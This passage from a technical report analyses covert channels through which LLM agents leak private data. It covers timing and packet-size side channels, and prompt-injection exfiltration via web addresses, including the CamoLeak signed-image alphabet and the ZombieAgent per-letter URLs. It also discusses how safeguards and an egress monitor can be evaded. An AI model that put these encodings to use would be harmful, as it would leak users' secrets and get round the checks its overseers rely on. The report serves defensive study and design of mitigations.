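The experiments used GIF only for such comparisons. For each action an agent took, the software ranked the input tokens by their influence and counted how many of the top ones were private data or injected instructions. A good method should score runs in which the agent broke the rules higher than other runs. With the top 50 tokens, GIF did so 91% and 92% of the time on two prompt-injection benchmarks, and 75% of the time on a benchmark for leaks of private data. A method based on the model's attention weights, which describe how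 much each token draws on earlier ones, did so 84%, 76% and 57% of the time.

In practice, Štorek and colleagues use a fast approximation that keeps the ranking almost intact, but its scores are off by about 36% even at its most precise setting. None of these tests shows that a stated number of bits is correct.

### Measured leaks compared with capacity

Free text can carry far more than anyone has measured in it. One of the requests that leaked most in the number experiment asked for 25 random two-digit numbers. Even a reply that follows this request exactly can take 100^25 forms, or 166 bits, so ten replies could carry 1,661 bits. A 450-word story of about 600 tokens could carry roughly 10,500 bits, at 17.6 bits per token. The measured leaks are tiny by comparison:

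| Output | Capacity | Measured leak | Size of the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten lists of 25 two-digit numbers | 1,661 bits | At least 6.1 bits (Gemini 3.1 Pro, best case) | 6.64 bits |
| One 450-word story | About 10,500 bits | At least 0.67 bit (Llama 4) | 1 bit, to tell two words apart |

The Gemini 3.1 Pro leak reveals 92% of the secret but would use less than 0.5% of the capacity of ten such lists.

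With a short list of labels, the capacity is small to begin with, and ordinary use may not fill even that. Suppose the mail model answers "billing" 90% of the time and the other five labels share the remaining 10% equally. Pandey and colleagues use the standard result that an output can't carry more mutual information than its own entropy, which here is

```
0.9 · log2(1/0.9) + 5 · 0.02 · log2(1/0.02) = 0.14 + 0.56 = 0.70 bit
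```

An answer chosen from six labels can reveal at most 2.58 bits, and less if some labels are used more often than others. If one label accounts for 90% of answers and the other five share the rest evenly, the limit is about 0.70 bits. It is lower still if those five are spread less evenly. A developer can estimate this limit from a log of past answers without knowing any secrets or training a decoder. The same approach fails for free text, because almost every text in the log would be different.

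The 0.70 bit is a measure of Shannon information and does not limit the chance of guessing a secret. Suppose a rule assigns "billing" to 900,000 of the million login codes and each of the other labels to 20,000. The label is still "billing" 90% of the time, but seeing the label raises the average chance of guessing the code from one in a million to six in a million, the maximum for any rule with six labels.

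The figure also describes only past behaviour. An attacker who steers the model can make it use all six labels equally often, which restores the full 2.58 bits per answer. An attacker who wants to avoid notice can keep "billing" at 90% of answers and still send up to 0.70 bit per answer by making the choice of label depend on whatever the attacker wants to know.

Pandey and colleagues directly measured how much this kind of restricted output leaks, using a small model and an artificial task. The 1.5-billion-parameter model read incident reports and wrote messages routing each report to one of 16 destinations. Each report also contained a private yes/no fact unrelated to the destination. A rigged sender generated up to 16 ordinary messages for each report and sent one whose exact wording encoded the private fact. An observer who knew the encoding rule recovered the fact in all 8,192 test rounds.

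The researchers then passed on only the destination, or a fixed rejection if the message named none. That left 17 possible outputs, or 4.09 bits. The observer's success rate fell to 49.95%, about the same as tossing a coin, while 98.6% of the reports still reached the right destination.

The output still used most of its capacity. With 16 equally likely destinations and so few errors, it carried at least 3.8 bits about the report, nearly all of them about the destination, which the receiver was meant to learn. The private fact was evenly split within every destination, so it could leak only through errors. Pandey and colleagues prove that this leak is at most twice the error rate, or 0.028 bits here.

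The rigged sender tried to signal only through the wording of its messages, not through the destinations. A sender that rejected every report whose private fact was "yes" would reveal the fact each time, but it would also turn away half the reports.

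## Leaks in deployed systems that the schema does not count

Suppose the mail model may answer only yes or no, but an answer can take up to ten seconds and the observer can time it to the nearest tenth of a second. The observer can then tell 100 delays apart, so

```
distinct outputs     2 × 100 = 200
limit per answer     log2 200 = 7.6 bits, not 1
```

One answer can now raise the chance of guessing a random six-digit login code from one in a million to 200 in a million. Three answers can reveal the whole code, because 200³ is eight million. The counting bound still holds if we count all 200 outputs, not just the two answers the schema describes.

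A hijacked model that is allowed to write notes before it answers can control the delay, since longer notes take more time. An honest model can also leak through timing. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) describes earlier work in which the total response time indicated the target language of a translation, because some languages typically need more tokens than others.

### What encryption leaves visible

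Someone who watches a network, such as an internet provider or a person on the same café wifi, can't read an encrypted answer but can see its size. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, adds a roughly constant amount to the length of each message, so the encrypted size can reveal the mail label. The six labels have five different lengths, from four letters for "work" to eight for "security", and only "travel" and "family" have the same length. If nothing else affects the message's size, an eavesdropper learns up to 2.3 bits. Sending a one-digit number instead of the label makes every message the same size.

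Chat services leak more because they stream their replies, sending text while the model is still generating it. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) found that many services sent each token as soon as it was ready, so packet sizes revealed each token's length. A huge number of sentences can fit the same sequence of lengths, so the researchers trained a language model to translate lengths into text, using sample replies from GPT-4, which tends to reuse phrases. Their model used each reconstructed sentence as context for the next.

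On 10,000 test replies, the attack recovered the topic of 54.5% of opening segments (roughly, first sentences) and nearly reproduced the wording of 29%. For whole replies, the figures were 38% and 5.5%. The paper's summary gives the higher pair as if it applied to whole replies. The test for topic recovery was also generous. It counted a reconstruction saying that alcohol can harm sleep patterns as a success when the original sentence said that alcohol can harm liver function. On captured network traffic, the success rate for opening segments ranged from 18%, where OpenAI's API sent tokens in pairs, to 53% for assistants in OpenAI's marketplace.

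McDonald and Bar Or, both at Microsoft, gave the eavesdropper the easier task of detecting whether a conversation was about one chosen topic. They took 100 phrasings of a question about the legality of money laundering and sent each one 100 times to each of 28 models, mixed in with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers to recognise the topic from the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets, then tested them on phrasings held out of training.

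The score combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that really concern the topic, with recall, the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models and 71% for the most resistant one, Amazon's Nova Lite.

Real conversations about money laundering are rare, so even a low rate of false alarms could produce more wrong flags than correct ones. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to a setting with 10,000 other conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 models, they estimate that an eavesdropper could find 5% to 20% of the target conversations without any false alarms. They advise reading this projection conservatively, and the sample is too small to establish it. A classifier that made no mistakes on all 11,716 unrelated questions could still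 have a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 3,900, which would produce two or three false alarms for every target conversation. If it caught one target in five, the top of the estimated range, it would raise about 13 wrong flags for each right one. A flag would still raise the probability that a conversation concerned money laundering from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 14.

The researchers notified the providers in June 2025 and published in November. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to act, and several never replied. All the published scores predate the fixes.

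### Padding, batching and fixed response times

OpenAI and Microsoft now add a field of random length to each streamed message, as the network company Cloudflare had done after the 2024 study. McDonald and Bar Or measured the effect of this padding and of two other defences on GPT-4o mini, which proved hard to protect:

| Defence | Score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | More data to send |
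| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Adding decoy packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Grouping tokens worked much better for most of the other models in their simulation. But Alibaba's Qwen models, which already sent about four tokens at a time, scored 99%. McDonald and Bar Or think the leak remaining after padding is probably too weak for practical use with current techniques. They also found that attacks kept improving as training data grew.

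None of these scores limits what a better classifier could learn. Setting a limit requires counting the sizes and times that an observer can still see. If a service sends each reply in one piece of up to 4,000 characters, the size alone can reveal about 12 bits. Padding every reply to the next multiple of 1,000 characters leaves only four possible sizes, or 2 bits, and adds about 500 characters per reply on average. Sending replies whole prevents chat users from reading along as the model writes, but it doesn't affect a program waiting for a single label.

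Delays need the same treatment. The service can hold back the yes/no answer from the opening example in several ways:

| When the service releases the answer | Limit per answer | Extra wait |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as it is ready | 7.6 bits | None |
| After a random delay of up to ten seconds | 2.0 bits | About five seconds on average |
| After one second if ready, otherwise after ten | 2.0 bits | Less than a second for quick answers, up to nine for others |
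| Always after ten seconds | 1 bit | Up to ten seconds |

The figure for random delay comes from the column maxima. If the service draws the extra delay from 100 equally likely steps, the observer can see 199 different total delays for each of the two answers. Each of these 398 outputs has a probability of at most 1/100 under any secret, so the maxima add up to at most 3.98, and the leak is at most log₂ 3.98, or about 2.0 bits. As with other random noise, an observer who can repeat the question learns more each time.

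Code outside the model has to control when answers are released and replace any answer that isn't ready after ten seconds with the fixed error message. The rule with two release times seems a sensible compromise where most answers take under a second. It allows one more bit of leakage than a fixed release time but spares most users the wait.

### An agent's web requests

An agent can leak a secret to a website's owner through the address it opens, even if it never writes the secret in its answer. A hundred freely chosen letters and digits in an address can carry 517 bits. A schema for the agent's final answer doesn't limit what the agent puts in the address.

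Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, measured how often this happens in a test system at eBay. A user asked an agent to summarise a web page that contained planted instructions to send a secret from the model's input to an outside server. The researchers varied where the instructions appeared on the page, whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the agent was to send the secret in one request or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

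The outside server received a request in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88%. In 95% of these successful attacks, the agent's reply to the user looked harmless, so a check of the reply alone would have missed the leak. In 120 control runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server.

Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable. At least one request arrived in 99% of single-request runs and in 77% of runs with four pieces. But splitting also hid the secret from filters that inspect each request separately. Lan and colleagues report that sensitive data appeared in the first request in 97% of single-request runs and 26% of split runs. The 26% figure is doubtful, because they also report that sensitive data appeared within the first three requests in only 16% of split runs, and by their own definition this share can't be smaller than the share for the first request.

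These rates are weak evidence about commercial products, because the agent used one small model with 7 billion parameters and a minimal system prompt, and had the secret directly in its input. Lan and colleagues argue that stronger models might be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. However, few attacks succeeded against the frontier models in the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, which suggests the opposite.

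A warning in the system prompt reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 67%, and marking the page's text as untrusted had no effect by itself. A list of permitted sites, enforced by code outside the model, blocked every attempt. However, the attacker's server was not on the list, and an attacker who can get an approved address can bypass this defence.

### Approved addresses as an alphabet

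In 2024 GitHub stopped its coding assistant, Copilot Chat, from showing images hosted on untrusted sites. Willison, in *GitHub Copilot Chat*, explains that an attacker could otherwise make the assistant display an image whose address contained private data. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes how a company researcher got around such restrictions in June 2025. GitHub fetches outside images through its own server, which accepts only addresses that GitHub has signed, so a hijacked assistant couldn't write a secret into a new address. But the researcher had obtained a signed address for each character in advance, and the order in which the victim's browser requested the images spelled out the secret.

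In demonstrations, he recovered the description of an unpublished security flaw from a private project and the results of a search for access keys. Each image request can carry up to 6.6 bits if the set of addresses covers the 95 printable characters. By August 14, GitHub had fixed the problem by disabling images in Copilot Chat entirely, which removed the observer's view of the channel.

OpenAI had a similar rule that ChatGPT could open only the exact web addresses it had been given. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an attack that complied with the rule. A planted email listed 37 fixed addresses, one for each letter, each digit and the space, and ChatGPT revealed private text by opening the addresses that spelled it out, one at a time. The site's owner saw which of the 37 addresses ChatGPT opened, so each request leaked 5.2 bits. In Radware's example, nine requests spelled out a nine-character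 name. Radware reported the flaw on September 26, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on December 16.

Both safeguards treated an address as safe because it contained no private data. But which address is requested can depend on private data, so a list of approved addresses is also an output set. With 36 addresses on the list, each request can reveal up to 5.2 bits, and the bits add up across requests as they do across repeated answers. Four requests are enough to leak a six-digit code, since 36⁴ is about 1.7 million, and 50 are enough for a 256-bit encryption key.

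The order of the requests carries much of this information. If ChatGPT opened one address for each digit of a six-digit login code and the requests arrived in a scrambled order, the observer would learn only how many times each digit occurs. There are 5,005 possible sets of digit counts, or 12.3 bits, compared with 19.9 bits for the full code. Radware restored the order by using separate addresses for each position in the text.

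### What OpenAI's public index changes

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a safeguard that lets an agent open a link automatically only if a separate crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web. Otherwise the agent must look for another source or the user must approve the link. OpenAI doesn't rely on a list of trusted sites because a trusted site may redirect the agent to an untrusted one, and strict lists produce so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

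This prevents an agent from silently opening a new address that contains a secret, but the agent can still signal through its choice of existing pages. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger notes that a large website probably already has 36 pages in the index, and that an attacker could use thousands. With 4,096 pages, each request would carry 12 bits, and two requests could reveal the login code. Rehberger adds that OpenAI acknowledges this kind of attack in its paper. He considers the new check a significant improvement but not a complete solution.

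He suggests storing pages for a short time or forbidding the agent to open the same address twice in a session. For an attacker with 36 indexed pages, different limits would have these effects:

| Limit on requests | Possible observations | Bits | Limit on the chance of guessing the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one | 37 | 5.2 | 0.004% |
| At most three | 47,989 | 15.6 | 4.8% |
| Each address once, order hidden | 2^36 | 36 | 100% |
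| Each address once, order visible | about 10^42 | 139.5 | 100% |

The counts include the case where the agent opens none of the pages. Forbidding repeat visits makes an attack more awkward but doesn't protect a short secret. Capping the number of requests does, but a cap of three would also stop the agent from doing most research tasks. A designer could apply the cap only after the agent has read private data, or only to sites that the user hasn't named.

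Asking the user to approve a request works best when the private data is visible in the web address. OpenAI's help pages give the example of a car-search link from its assistant that reveals to the site that the user lives in London. The company's Safe Url system shows the user what the software has detected and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request. But a user asked to approve one of Radware's addresses would have seen nothing private in it, only a single letter at the end.

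If the observer cannot see the requests, the system does not need to judge each address. Messaging programs such as Slack fetch a preview when someone posts a link, so the site receives the address before anyone clicks. Willison (2024) passes on Rehberger's advice that programs posting to Slack can turn these previews off. Similarly, an agent could read only copies of pages that the crawler had already stored. The site's owner would then see no request that depended on the user's data, but the agent would sometimes read outdated pages.

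### A monitor tested against known encodings

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes software that inspects everything an agent sends out. It standardizes text by removing invisible characters, look-alike letters and unusual spacing, and it can have another model rephrase the message. It also reduces the detail in images and sound, estimates how many hidden bits may go to each recipient, and limits that number.

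Metere tested his software with fifteen programs that hide data in text, images or sound. For each, he measured the mutual information between the hidden bits and the bits that a matching decoder recovered after the software had run. It was zero for every channel the software could destroy. The software could only restrict the channel that used the average brightness of images, because destroying it would have ruined the picture.

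Those zeros show that the software defeats fifteen known methods, but they don't bound the remaining capacity. A decoder's score is only a lower estimate of a leak, and in Metere's threat model the attacker can choose an encoding after studying the defence. Rephrasing also has to preserve a message's meaning, which can carry a secret. For example, a hijacked agent could send 2.3 bits by choosing which of the five weekdays to propose for a meeting, and no filter should change that day.

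Metere accepts that an agent can always leak one bit by sending a message or staying silent. He aims to make leaks too slow to be useful. To limit leaks through timing, the software can add random delays, which add little overhead, or release messages on a fixed schedule. He notes that only constant-rate sending closes the timing channel completely. Hiding silence as well would require dummy messages whenever the agent has nothing to send.

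### What incident reports can establish

CamoLeak and ZombieAgent prove that the channels existed, because the researchers recovered secrets they had chosen. Each demonstration gives only a lower estimate of capacity. For example, Radware sent one character per request, but a longer list of addresses would have carried more per request.

Neither report shows how often anyone used the channel to steal data. Both describe demonstrations by security companies, which have a commercial interest in publishing serious flaws. The OECD database entry *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026) states that thefts occurred before OpenAI fixed the flaw, but the site labels this summary as AI-generated, and Radware's report mentions no victims. Anyone counting incidents from the database could therefore record a demonstration as a theft.

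The reports show that the same kind of leak keeps recurring. Rehberger says he reported an early version to OpenAI in 2023 and that researchers have since found dozens of similar leaks across the industry. OpenAI added its first safeguard in December 2023, but he found that the company's macOS and iOS apps lacked it.

A victim may see only a normal reply, so the shortage of confirmed thefts isn't evidence that attackers ignore these channels. The provider is better placed to find thefts, since it could search its logs for sessions in which an agent quickly opened many nearly identical addresses. An attacker who used varied, ordinary pages would be harder to find.
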